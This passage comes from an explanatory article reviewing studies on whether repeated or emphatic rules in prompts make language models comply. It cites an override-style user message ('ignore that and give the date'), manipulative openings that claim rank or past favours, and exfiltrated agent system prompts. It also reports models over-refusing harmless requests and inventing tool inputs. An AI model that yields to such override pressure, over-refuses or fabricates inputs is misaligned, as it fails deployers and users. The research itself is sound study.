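Models followed the instruction more often when their answers varied. They followed it 43% of the time on average in tasks such as translating into Russian despite earlier translations into French, compared with 27% for fixed sentences. Camassa and Shiller tested three models on two further tasks to find out why. In one, the models had to read each question and answer with a single word, science or humanities, and they did about as badly as with fixed sentences. In the other, they wrote varied facts on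 a set topic, regardless of the question, and did as well as on the translation-type tasks or better. Variety in the replies therefore seems to matter more than thinking about the question. A product that returns labels or stock phrases may be more vulnerable than one that writes prose.

Reasoning before answering helped on the varied tasks as well as on the fixed sentences, though that comparison included only two models. It raised compliance from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% for Hermes-4 70B. In one of the remaining failures, after 43 French translations, Hermes reasoned that the user must have asked for Russian by mistake and answered in French.

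Reasoning step by step can make models considerably worse at following instructions, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* when they tested more than 20 models on two sets of instructions. A deployer would have to test whether reasoning helps in their own product.

A reminder just before the answer had mixed results too. Camassa and Shiller described both the required behavior and the planted one, then asked each model to predict which it would produce. This raised GPT-5.2's compliance on fixed sentences by 23 percentage points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 27. Because the question also mentioned the unwanted behavior, it isn't a clean test of repeating a rule. Their main results also come from models that nobody had warned about the planted replies, so those results don't show how much a deployer could help by explaining that the earlier replies were wrong.

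Training can also leave a model without a general habit of prioritizing instructions over examples, which is different from teaching it to prefer the opposite of a rule. Lacking that habit would affect many different rules at once. Camassa and Shiller compared versions of one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from successive stages of its post-training. After learning from example answers, the model followed the instruction in 4% of trials on the varied tasks. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers raised this to 22%.

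In a real product, the contrary examples may come from the model itself. If it breaks a rule once, the harness usually keeps that reply in the conversation, where it becomes the first contrary example. Removing or correcting the reply would address this more directly than repeating the rule in the system prompt.

### Fragile wording

A model may also follow a rule in one wording but miss it in another with the same meaning. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with 541 tasks with checkable requirements, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. They made nine variants of each task. Three rephrased it, three added a compatible requirement, and three changed a detail of the requirement or the situation, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450".

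GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original tasks but only 78.4% when it had to pass all ten versions of a task. This relative drop of 18.3% was the smallest among the 46 models tested. The largest was 61.8%, for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

The effect of wording alone is smaller than 18.3%, because six of the nine variants changed more than the wording. GPT-5 passed the original and all three paraphrases on 90.4% of tasks. On another 5.5%, about 30 tasks, it passed the original but failed at least one paraphrase.

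Passing every version is also a stricter test than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version and the outcomes were independent, it would pass all four only 85% of the time. Its actual score was higher because its failures clustered in certain tasks. The result shows that on a small share of tasks, success can depend on which paraphrase the model receives, though some of those cases may be ordinary variation between runs. It doesn't show that GPT-5 does worse on paraphrases in general.

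Small changes to a number can also make a model miss a rule. In a preliminary test, Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in 48 prompts for Qwen3-8B. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many of the replies fail. A trained preference for longer answers would not explain that, because the second limit is slightly easier to meet.

This sensitivity makes it hard for authors to learn from their own revisions. Changing "Do not include links" to "You must NEVER include links" adds emphasis, but it also changes the wording. If the links disappear, a paraphrase without the added emphasis might have worked equally well. An author who tries several versions and stops at the first success will tend to credit the last thing added, which in many prompts will be the capitals.

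### What repetition and emphasis could do

Repetition could help with several of these failures, so if it works, that does not show that the model had a tendency that conflicted with the rule. The table gives the likely effects for each cause. Only the effect of repetition on fading attention comes from a direct test, and the other entries are inferences from the studies above.

| Cause | Repeating the rule | Adding emphasis |
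|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Should help if the new copy comes late in the text. Restating instructions every turn cut the loss of accuracy from about 20% to 5%. | Could help if capitals attract attention, but an emphasized rule at the start would still fade. |
| Too many rules | Might rescue the repeated rule, but lengthens a crowded prompt and could make other failures likelier. | Might move failures to other rules. Emphasizing every rule would single out none. |
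| Contradictory rules | Might make the model choose the repeated rule more often, and so break the other one more often. | Likely to have the same effect, unless both rules already have emphasis. |
| Contrary examples | More likely to help after the examples than before them. Removing the examples should work better. | Probably weak against a long run of examples, which emphasis leaves in place. |
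| Fragile wording | A second version in different words might succeed where the first failed. An exact copy has less to offer. | Might work only because it changes the wording, in which case a calm paraphrase could do as well. |

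## Do capitals and forceful wording make a model comply?

A fair test of emphasis changes only the emphasis. A researcher writes the same rule twice, once plainly and once with capitals or a forceful phrase, has the model answer many requests under each version, and counts the replies that follow the rule. The choice of rule also matters, because if a model already follows the plain version 97% of the time, emphasis can raise compliance by at most three percentage points.

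Small gains take many replies to detect. If the plain rule works half the time, ten replies per version will often show a gap of 20 points by chance alone. With 100 replies per version, the margin of error is still about 14 points either way, and reducing it to three points takes more than 2,000 replies per version.

Since a change of wording can affect compliance by itself, a careful researcher would also test a third version, with a calm phrase of the same length, as a control. Researchers have met some of these conditions, but rarely all in one study.

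### A forceful sentence in the system prompt

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, avoided the ceiling by putting one rule in the system prompt and an incompatible rule in the user's message, along with a task such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. The six conflicts were English against French, capitals against lower case, at least 300 words against fewer than 50, at least ten sentences against fewer than five, using two keywords against avoiding them, and writing "like" at least five times against fewer than twice. They tested each conflict on 100 tasks, with each rule placed once in the system prompt, for a total of 1,200 prompts, and used a program to check the replies.

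For the emphasized version, the researchers put "You must always follow this constraint" before the rule in the system prompt. The words were in ordinary lower case, so the experiment tests forceful wording but not capitals. They also repeated every test with longer prompts, in which a rule took about 90 words instead of ten. The table shows how often each model obeyed the system prompt's rule.

| Model | Rule alone (short) | Conflict, plain (short) | Conflict, emphasized (short) | Conflict, plain (long) | Conflict, emphasized (long) |
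|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 17.8% | 25.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 35.8% | 40.7% |

Emphasis raised compliance by about 10 points on average with the short prompts and just under 5 with the long ones. In log-odds, the gains on short prompts ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, compared with the 0.5 assumed in the earlier sketch. Differences of two points or less could easily be chance, so emphasis may have had no effect on Qwen. Even with emphasis, only GPT-4o followed the system prompt more than half the time, and only on short prompts. All six models date from 2024.

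Part of the gain may come from the information the wording adds rather than its forcefulness. "You must always follow this constraint" implies that the rule holds even if a user asks for something else, which the plain version leaves unclear. A calm sentence giving the system prompt priority might have worked as well.

Changes that add no emphasis also had large effects. When Geng and colleagues copied the task into the system prompt, GPT-4o mini's compliance rose by 11.5 points (more than emphasis had added), while GPT-4o's fell by 15.7 points. Lengthening the prompts alone doubled Claude's compliance with the plain rule.

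The smaller gains on long prompts should concern deployers, whose system prompts can run to thousands of words. A six-word sentence may have less effect beside a 90-word rule. The longer user messages could also be forceful themselves. One example in the paper asks for a reply "adhering strictly to" its limit, so both sides used emphasis in that case.

Geng and colleagues also measured which rule a model prefers when nothing marks either as more important. They put both in the user's message and calculated

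bias = (A − B) / (A + B)

where A is the share of replies that obeyed only one rule and B the share that obeyed only its opposite. Zero means no preference. Many of the biases were larger than 0.5 in one direction or the other, which means that the model chose one rule more than three times as often as the other. All six models preferred lower case to capitals, ten or more sentences to fewer than five, and leaving the keywords out. They disagreed about length: Qwen strongly preferred fewer than 50 words, and the small Llama preferred more than 300.

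According to the researchers, these preferences often outweighed the system prompt's priority. They suspect that the preference for lower case comes from the training text, which is mostly lower case. If so, telling a model to write in capitals is a minor case of instructing it against a habit it learned in training. But the table averages such rules with rules that the model was inclined to follow anyway, so it can't show whether emphasis helps more against a strong habit or a weak one.

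In another experiment, Geng and colleagues put both rules in the user's message and attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, a scientific journal and a blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. Qwen followed the higher-status rule 34% to 47% of the time, compared with 10% for a plain rule in the system prompt. They concluded that social rank influences models more than the system prompt does.

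That comparison overstates the labels' effect. Each rule had the higher-status label equally often, so a model that ignored the labels could still have followed the higher-status rule in up to half of its replies. Only GPT-4o mini (56% to 62%) and Claude with the majority-of-experts label (53%) exceeded half.

### Capital letters on their own

In *Does SHOUTING at LLMs help?*, S. Anand tested the effect of capitals alone. The system prompt told the model to respond with the single token 42. The user's message, written either in ordinary letters or entirely in capitals, told it to ignore that and give today's date. The better models, including o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 3 Beta, tended to obey the system prompt, but they followed the user's message about 2 to 3 percentage points more often when it was in capitals. The system prompt and the capitals had little effect on the weaker models.

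Anand took ten samples per model, so one model's score can only move in steps of ten points. A gain of 2.5 points across several models amounts to one changed reply in 40. Anand cites the small sample and weak effect as reasons for caution. The test also used only one rule and put the capitals in the user's message, where they helped a user override the system prompt. A deployer would want to know whether capitals in the system prompt prevent that. Still, the comparison is cleaner than most in that the words stayed the same.

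### Urgency, past favors and claims of rank

Wording can also add pressure in subtler ways. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 short openings for a request, such as "In crisis mode - need help right now with". They gave five open models 50 pairs of conflicting requests, such as arguing that remote work improves productivity and arguing that it reduces it. Each pair appeared in one user message, with the opening before the second request. Another model judged whether the reply satisfied the first request, the second, both or neither. This measures compliance with a user's request rather than with a standing rule.

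Without an opening, the models attempted both requests between 75% and 97% of the time, depending on the model. As a control, the researchers inserted meaningless text of similar length. The two Qwen3 models then followed only the second request in 42% of cases, so even nonsense can have a sizable effect. With meaningful openings, the figures were 60% and 64%. The other three models also followed the second request more often after a meaningful opening than after nonsense.

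The three most effective of the 13 kinds of opening were reminders of past favors, claims to be someone in charge, and direct orders to put the request first. Urgency ranked somewhere between fourth and eleventh. With the ten best individual openings, models followed only the second request 74% to 85% of the time. The ranking was similar across models, with an agreement coefficient of 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement.

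A direct order such as "Make this the sole focus right now" isn't pure emphasis, since it includes an instruction to drop the other request. But openings such as "I've been patient and understanding with you" worked just as well without mentioning the other request.

Appeals to consensus had some of the weakest effects, although they had the largest effect in *Control Illusion*. The wording may explain the difference. *Control Illusion* used the endorsement of a rule by a majority of experts, whereas the new openings included "Most AI assistants I've tested have been able to do this task", which only suggests that the task is feasible.

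The position of the opening also limits what deployers can learn from these figures. In a preliminary test, Geng and colleagues found that compliance varied much less when the opening came before the first request, though models still attempted both requests in more than 60% of those cases. They placed the opening later in the main experiment because its wording could make more difference there. A system prompt comes before the user's message, so forceful wording there may have less effect. The researchers used no system prompts or threats.

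### Threats, deadlines and right answers

The best-known claims about threats concern the quality of answers. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, for example, has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, tested this claim on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times each under every prompt. The prompts included threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, and offers of a thousand-dollar or trillion-dollar tip.

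Overall, the threats and tips made no meaningful difference. Each set of questions had 40 comparisons with the ordinary prompt, and five were statistically significant for science and ten for engineering. Chance would produce about two in each set if no prompt had any effect, so a few of the differences are probably real, but most were small. The largest gain was almost 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions with a prompt saying the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. A fake email threatening to shut the model down made both Gemini models worse, because they sometimes responded to the email instead of the question.

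Meincke and colleagues also report swings of up to 36 points on single questions, but some of that is probably noise. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 trials with the same prompt can differ by 28 points, and the experiment included thousands of such comparisons.

These tests measure accuracy, not compliance. A threat can't supply an answer that a model is unable to produce, but a model that keeps adding a friendly sentence before its JSON is able to leave it out. A threat could therefore fail to improve test scores and still help a model follow a rule.

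Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, also measured accuracy, by giving five OpenAI models 164 programming problems and running the resulting code against hidden tests. The prompts combined three levels each of urgency, required format and assigned persona, giving 27 versions. The moderate urgency message stressed importance and asked for thorough, accurate work. The extreme one described a production outage and a threat to the reader's job.

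On average across the formats and personas, the extreme urgency message raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 76.6% to 80.2%. GPT-4o's rate was 80.8% with no urgency message, 86.2% with the moderate one and 83.5% with the extreme one. The two GPT-4.1 models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions more closely, changed by less than 1.5 points. They already solved about 88% of the problems, so they had less room to improve.

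The gains disappeared in some combinations. GPT-4o mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the bare prompt and 82.9% with extreme urgency alone, but only 73.2% when the prompt combined moderate urgency, a senior developer persona and a demand for JSON. Jadhav and colleagues calculate that this is 12.2 points lower than it would have been if the separate effects had simply added up. However, they measure every effect against the bare prompt, so a bare-prompt score that was low by chance would exaggerate both the benefit of urgency and the loss from combining instructions.

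The experiment did require replies in JSON, a rule that a model could break. But the researchers' software repaired malformed JSON before running the code, so a reply could break the rule and still count as a success. The success rates therefore don't show whether urgency made the models stick to JSON.

### Demands for a straight answer

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a paper by a high-school student, tested how a prompt's tone affects hedging. The student put 100 questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in three versions: one that invited caveats, the bare question, and one that ended with "No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o mini then scored each reply from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (avoids giving a definite answer).

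On matters of opinion, the average score fell from 2.38 with the invitation to 1.59 with the bare question and 0.43 with the demand. The demand is a rule against hedging, so these large differences show that models obey such a rule, but they can't show whether a polite version would have worked less well. The student acknowledges that the versions differ in content as well as tone. Each model answered each version only once, and a human who rescored 100 replies gave exactly the same score for 67 of them.

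In one reply, Claude Haiku first obeyed the user's request to leave out qualifiers and wrote that eating meat is unethical. It then hedged by adding that it had removed the qualifiers because the user asked, and that the result was misleading.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI recommend

Anthropic now advises developers to tone down their prompts for newer models. Its *Prompting best practices* explains that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did, so wording that developers once needed to make a model use a tool at all may now make it use the tool too often. Anthropic suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...", but gives no figures with this advice.

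Anthropic also recommends giving a reason. Instead of "NEVER use ellipses", a developer might explain that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and won't know how to pronounce them. The improved version keeps the word "never" but puts it in lower case and adds the reason, so a developer who sees an improvement can't tell which change caused it.

Anthropic still uses emphasis in the same guide's sample prompts, though. They include "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points" and an instruction that the model "MUST read the file" before answering. Another sample prompt, on web design, ends with an exclamation that it is critical to think outside the box.

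OpenAI's advice has moved in a similar direction. *Using GPT-4.1*, which covers a 2025 model, recommends a single firm, unequivocal sentence when the model does something unexpected, and says this is almost always enough. Yet the prompt behind the model's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, capitalizes MUST, NEVER and an entire sentence assuring the model that it doesn't need the internet. OpenAI credits three short reminders, one of them containing a capitalized MUST, with raising the score by close to 20%. That figure compares prompts with and without the reminders, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the capitals.

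The Prompt Index's *Mastering GPT-4.1* summarizes the advice on capitals and incentives as avoiding heavy use of either at first, because GPT-4.1 might follow them too strictly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns against "unnecessary absolute rules" and associates words such as ALWAYS and NEVER with older prompts. The latest guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, does not discuss capitals or incentives. Its sample prompts have no capitalized commands but keep some forceful words, as in the requirement that a final answer "must always be fully self-contained".

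Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes the most drastic change. For Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This suggests much of the prompt had become unnecessary for code quality. But Anthropic removed plain and emphatic text together, and a coding evaluation may not detect a broken rule about, say, comment length.

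### Overshoot

The problem Anthropic describes with tools is overshoot, in which a model applies an emphasized rule to cases it was never meant to cover. The same emphasis can help one model and harm another. In an invented example, a shop's assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 200 require a search of the stock. With an older model, adding "CRITICAL: You MUST" might raise the number of necessary searches from 120 to 170 and pointless ones from 8 to 24. A newer model might already make 190 of the necessary searches under a plain rule, so the same wording could add at most 10 more, but it might raise the number of pointless searches from 16 to 160.

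Compliance rates don't measure overshoot, because they count only the requests to which a rule applies. In the example, the newer model's compliance would rise from 95% to nearly 100% while the assistant became slower and more expensive. A deployer who tests emphasis therefore also needs to test requests that the rule shouldn't affect. In the attention-boosting experiments, which included such requests, models refused more harmless requests when a refusal rule received more attention.

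Absolute wording can also lead a model to make things up. The Prompt Index gives the example of a rule that the model must always call a tool. If the user hasn't supplied the information the tool needs, the model may invent it. The Prompt Index suggests keeping the rule but adding an exception that tells the model to ask the user for any missing information.

Overshoot doesn't require capitals, however. Claude Code's old system prompt included a rule, in lower case, never to write comment blocks of more than one line. Anthropic says this was wrong for some requests, since very complex code may need a longer explanation and some users want one. The company accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments without such a rule. It has since replaced the rule with an instruction to match the comments in the surrounding code. Anthropic also warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]"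 leads to excessive use, although the wording isn't emphatic. When a rule is too broad, softening its wording may help less than stating when it applies.

More generally, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. The company recommends removing them if the model does better without them.

### How large is the effect?

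When models from 2024 had to choose between conflicting rules, one forceful sentence in the system prompt raised compliance by roughly 5 to 10 points on average. The gain for individual models ranged from nothing to about 17 points. The average gain is large enough to matter to a deployer but too small to make a rule dependable. Anand's test is too small to estimate the effect of capitals alone, and the studies of threats and urgency don't report compliance rates for a standing rule.

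These figures are hard to extend to current models. GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 may obey a plain rule so often that emphasis can barely improve compliance. But Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggests that newer models can react more strongly to forceful wording, and with more side effects.

The experiments also leave open whether forceful wording helps an instruction override a trained habit, the case that matters most for fighting the weights. *Control Illusion* tested system prompt rules against conflicting user instructions, whereas the rule in OpenAI's image note opposed a trained habit of talking, which no user had asked for. A direct test would take a current model with a known habit, such as ending replies with an offer of help, and compare a plain ban on the habit with the same ban in capitals, the ban plus a threat, and the ban plus a calm addition as long as the threat.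 Around 2,000 replies to each version would be enough to detect a gain in compliance of about five percentage points, and the test should include some requests for which the offer is appropriate.

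## Does saying a rule more than once make a model comply?

OpenAI's image note told GPT-4o three times to end its turn. Whether repetition works depends on its form. A developer can send the whole prompt twice, including the user's request, or restate a single rule within the prompt, as OpenAI did. A developer can also state a rule at the start of a conversation and remind the model of it several turns later. Sending the whole prompt twice has produced the most striking results, but they concern whether answers are correct, not whether the model follows rules.

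### Sending the whole prompt twice

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) pasted a second copy of each prompt directly after the first. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, on five standard sets of questions and two list puzzles they had designed to show the method's benefits. They ran the three multiple-choice sets both with the question first and with the options first, for a total of ten tests per model, or 70 in all.

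When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 tests and significantly reduced it in none. The threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would produce only three or four significant improvements and about as many reductions. On a puzzle that asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated words.

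The method works because these models process each word using the words before it but not the words after it. In the prompt "Ann Bo Cy second?", which asks for the second name in the list, the model processes the names before it reaches the question.

| Word | What it can draw on in the first copy | What it can draw on in the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Nothing | The whole first copy |
| Bo | Ann | The whole first copy, then Ann |
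| Cy | Ann, Bo | The whole first copy, then Ann, Bo |
| second? | Ann, Bo, Cy | The whole first copy, then Ann, Bo, Cy |

When the model first processes "Bo", it has no indication that the name's position will matter. When it reaches "second?", it can look back at "Bo", but only at what it computed there before reaching the question. In the second copy, the model has already processed the question, so it can mark "Bo" as the answer when it reaches the name. This makes little difference with three names, but 50 are enough for it to matter. The same mechanism explains why repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question.

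A model that reasons before answering can get much of this benefit by restating the question in its reasoning. When Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, repetition improved results in five tests, worsened them in one and made no significant difference in 22. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the text model Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating the question raised the model's average accuracy by 3.1 points when it had to answer directly, but by only 0.7 points with the default prompts.

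Neither study measured whether a model follows a rule it tends to break. When GPT-4o added text after producing images, the cause probably wasn't that it had misread the instruction to stay silent. Sending the whole prompt twice might help a model recognize that a rule applies, since it would process the second copy of the rule after the user's request. But if the request conflicts with the rule, both are repeated, and there is no obvious reason why repetition would strengthen the rule more than the request.

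### Restating one rule within a prompt

Few studies have directly tested rule repetition. The clearest test is *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (Lavrenko, 2026), which gave seven open models 300 multiple-choice medical questions. An instruction told the models to work through each question under eight headings and not to choose an answer before the third. Lavrenko put this instruction in the system prompt, just before the question, just after it, or in several of these places. Software checked whether each reply completed all eight parts.

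| Position of the instruction | Copies | Complete replies |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1 | 88.8% |
| Before the question | 1 | 92.6% |
| After the question | 1 | 89.3% |
| System prompt and before | 2 | 91.5% |
| System prompt and after | 2 | 94.5% |
| Before and after | 2 | 93.5% |
| All three | 3 | 93.2% |

On average, replies were complete 90.2% of the time with one copy of the rule and 93.2% with two, so the second copy prevented about 30% of the remaining failures. The third copy added almost nothing. In the log-odds sketch, the second copy adds about 0.4 and the third about 0.01.

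The position of the rule mattered about as much as the number of copies. Moving a single copy from the system prompt to just before the question gained 3.8 points, and the best pair of copies beat the best single copy by only 1.9 points. A developer who adds a second copy in a better place may therefore credit repetition for a gain that comes partly from position.

Repeating the instruction made the models more thorough, but they also broke one part of it more often. The instruction prohibited choosing an answer early, yet the share of replies in which they did so rose from 1.5% with one copy to 2.3% with two and 3.1% with three. The accuracy of their final answers was 60.2% with either one copy or two.

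Some of the improvement was too slight for a person to notice. Lavrenko compared 30 pairs of replies without knowing which was which. In each pair, the software had failed the reply to the single instruction and passed the reply to the repeated one. He saw no difference in 20 pairs and preferred the reply to the repeated instruction in the other ten.

In another experiment, Lavrenko combined repetition with software that edits a model's answer as the model writes it. On 1,000 questions about sudden sensorineural hearing loss, repeating the rule raised the share of replies that mentioned steroids, the intended treatment, from 84% to 97%. On 1,000 questions about conductive hearing loss, a different condition, repetition lowered the share of replies that kept to the right diagnosis from 79% to 74%. This resembles the overshoot that Anthropic describes for forceful wording, although the editing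 software may have contributed.

An older test is closer to OpenAI's problem because it involved models that kept explaining themselves when told not to. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses*, Hanafi, Saad and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to rate the severity of depression in 1,000 social media posts with a single number. They then added a line repeating the instruction to answer concisely and without explanation. Unusable replies fell from 102 to 11 out of 7,000 across the seven models. Llama 3 8B accounted for most of the drop, going from 57 to 7, and Claude 3 Haiku went from 18 to 4.

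The effect on accuracy varied more. Llama 3 70B gained 7.3 points and Llama 3 8B gained 6.3, while Mistral Medium gained nothing. Gemini 1.0 Pro gained 3.9 points although all its replies had been usable before, so better formatting can't explain its improvement. The count of unusable replies is also only a rough measure of obedience, because a reply that broke the rule by adding an explanation still counted as usable if it contained exactly one valid number. Still, the result suggests a single restatement can help counter a trained habit, at least in models from 2024.

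### A general reminder at the end

Some prompts end with a sentence that points back to the rules without restating them. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, reports that such a reminder, together with a capitalized heading, raised compliance with formatting rules from 67–88% to at least 90%. However, the version with the reminder also asked for less work. The plain version might ask for an essay in capitals and the answer to a trivia question, while the version with the reminder asked only for the trivia answer in capitals.

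Mittal also ran a fairer comparison, in which the prompts differed only in whether they ended with the reminder. Average compliance was higher with the reminder by 5.8 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Each average comes from about 120 prompts per version, so chance could explain all three gains. Compliance was 25 points higher with the reminder in some combinations of rules and tasks and 30 points lower in others, but each combination had only ten prompts, so three replies could account for a 30-point difference.

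### Why repeated statements stop adding up

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* that, for a broad class of models, repeating a statement enough times does not always persuade the model, even though each copy may seem to add evidence. They study a question followed by many identical copies of a statement asserting a particular answer.

The core of the argument is that attention computes a weighted average. Suppose that the rest of the prompt has a total weight of F and each copy of the statement has a weight of c. With N copies, the statement's share of attention is

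share = Nc / (F + Nc)

If the rest of the prompt weighs as much as one copy (F = c), one copy gets 50% of the attention, two get 67%, six get 86% and seven get 87.5%. As copies are added, the share approaches 100%, and the result approaches what the model would compute if it attended only to the statement. The gains level off later in a long prompt. If the rest of the prompt weighs 20 times as much as one copy, seven copies raise the share from 5% to 26%, and an eighth would add nearly three points.

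The full proof must account for many layers and for how models encode position. Hu and colleagues show that copies deep inside a long run of repetitions end up with nearly identical internal representations, so the averaging argument applies again at the next layer. As copies are added, the gap between the model's scores for the asserted answer and its original answer therefore approaches a limit, which differs from question to question. If the limit favors the assertion, the answer will change after enough copies, which could mean a few or hundreds. If it favors the original answer, adding more copies won't change the answer in the long run.

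The researchers tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on up to 1,000 copies. At 1,000 copies, most layers had nearly stopped changing. An estimate of the limit predicted whether the answer would change with an average accuracy of 80% to 86%, depending on whether the original and asserted answers were right or wrong. But the published scores imply that, for five of the six models, the great majority of correct predictions were for answers that did change, so the evidence that some answers resist repetition indefinitely is weaker.

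The proof doesn't depend on the meaning of the repeated text, so it should also hold for a rule copied many times in a row. But it doesn't show whether the limit is high enough to overcome a trained habit. In the log-odds sketch, suppose that copies of a rule can add at most 4 in total. A model with a contrary tendency of −3 would then obey up to 73% of the time, but one with a tendency of −6 would obey at most 12% of the time. Real prompts also differ from the proof's setting because they spread a few copies among other instructions and often vary the wording.

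More copies can even weaken an effect before it levels off. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times, began a new sentence, and measured the probability the model assigned to that noun as the next word. In 12 of 13 models, the average probability peaked before 30 copies and then fell, and in eight of them the peak came at five copies or fewer. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 22% after three copies and 6.5% after 30. But when the next word came directly after the repeated nouns, the probability rose and leveled off in the three models Wang checked. These tests used isolated words, so they don't establish that a rule stated seven times works less well than one stated three times.

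### Reminders later in a conversation

A reminder several turns into a conversation can counter problems that didn't exist at the start, such as fading attention or a run of bad replies. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, took rules from real conversations and found that compliance with even one rule at a time could fall by more than 11% as a simulated conversation went on. Venkateswaran and Contractor's test of restating the instructions at every turn remains the clearest evidence that reminders help.

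*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested occasional reminders on three open models playing customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. The researchers restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns, and another model rated how well the customers kept to their role and goal. The reminders raised the average rating from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. They also moved the models' word choices 6% to 12% closer to those of GPT-4.1, which the researchers used as a standard. But in a separate task with formatting rules, the estimated long-run gap between Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 grew slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

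More frequent reminders may add little. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), simulated characters lost about five points on one scale between checkpoints with no reminder in between, and hardly changed when there was one. Part of that difference comes from an early drop before the first reminder. But raising the number of reminders from three to five slowed the average decline only from 2.66 to 2.40 points per step for one kind of reminder, and from 2.19 to 2.12 for another. The researchers ran the two schedules separately, so such small differences are hard to interpret.

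A single reminder can also fail when the model's own mistakes are still in the conversation. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a model that had to keep a running count while irrelevant text interrupted it at every step. Giving it the correct count each time worked better than adding neutral text of the same length, so the content of the reminder mattered. But a single correction had no visible effect in 5 of 15 runs, and the model continued from its own wrong number. The experiment tested a count rather than a rule, but a reminder of a rule could fail in the same way if the model copies its earlier violations.

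The harness should supply the reminder, because a small model may not be able to write its own. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B followed 89% of the current rules at the first turn of a conversation and 65% at the eighth. When it had to list the current rules before each answer, the share it followed fell by 21 percentage points. Its lists were correct 0.3% of the time. They left out real rules and included false ones drawn from the content of the task.

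### How a seventh copy survives

None of these experiments compares one, two and seven copies of a rule that opposes a model's known habit. If Lavrenko's results are typical, most of the benefit comes from the first two copies, and a seventh would do very little. The seventh could still stay in a prompt for years because its effect would be too small to measure.

Suppose a model follows a rule 98% of the time with six copies of it in the prompt and 98.1% of the time with seven. The seventh copy prevents one failure per 1,000 replies. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, a prompt writer would need about 300,000 replies from each version. The writer is more likely to see one violation, add a copy and try the prompt 20 times. Even if the new copy does nothing, there is a 67% chance that all 20 replies will follow the rule, and the writer will probably conclude that the copy worked.

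Deleting copies of a rule one at a time can make repetition look useless when it isn't. If any two copies are enough, removing any one of seven changes nothing. A prompt's author could conclude that all seven are useless, delete them together and bring the fault back. Different copies may also matter for different requests. In the leaked Fable prompt, a copy of the quotation limit beside the search instructions might help with web searches even if it adds nothing elsewhere.

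## What do coding agents' prompts repeat, and what might that say about their training?

Coding agents are a good place to look for repeated rules because several companies sell similar products that run on different models. In February 2026, Breunig and Srihari Sriraman of nilenso compared the system prompts of six agents that run in a terminal: Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenHands and Kimi CLI. They used exfiltrated prompts, meaning text extracted from a running agent. Sriraman's program, context-viewer, divided each prompt into pieces and grouped them by meaning, so they could compare how much text each company gave to topics such as personality or workflow. Over a third of Cursor's prompt for GPT-5 covered personality and steering. Kimi's prompt, the shortest, had no workflow guidance.

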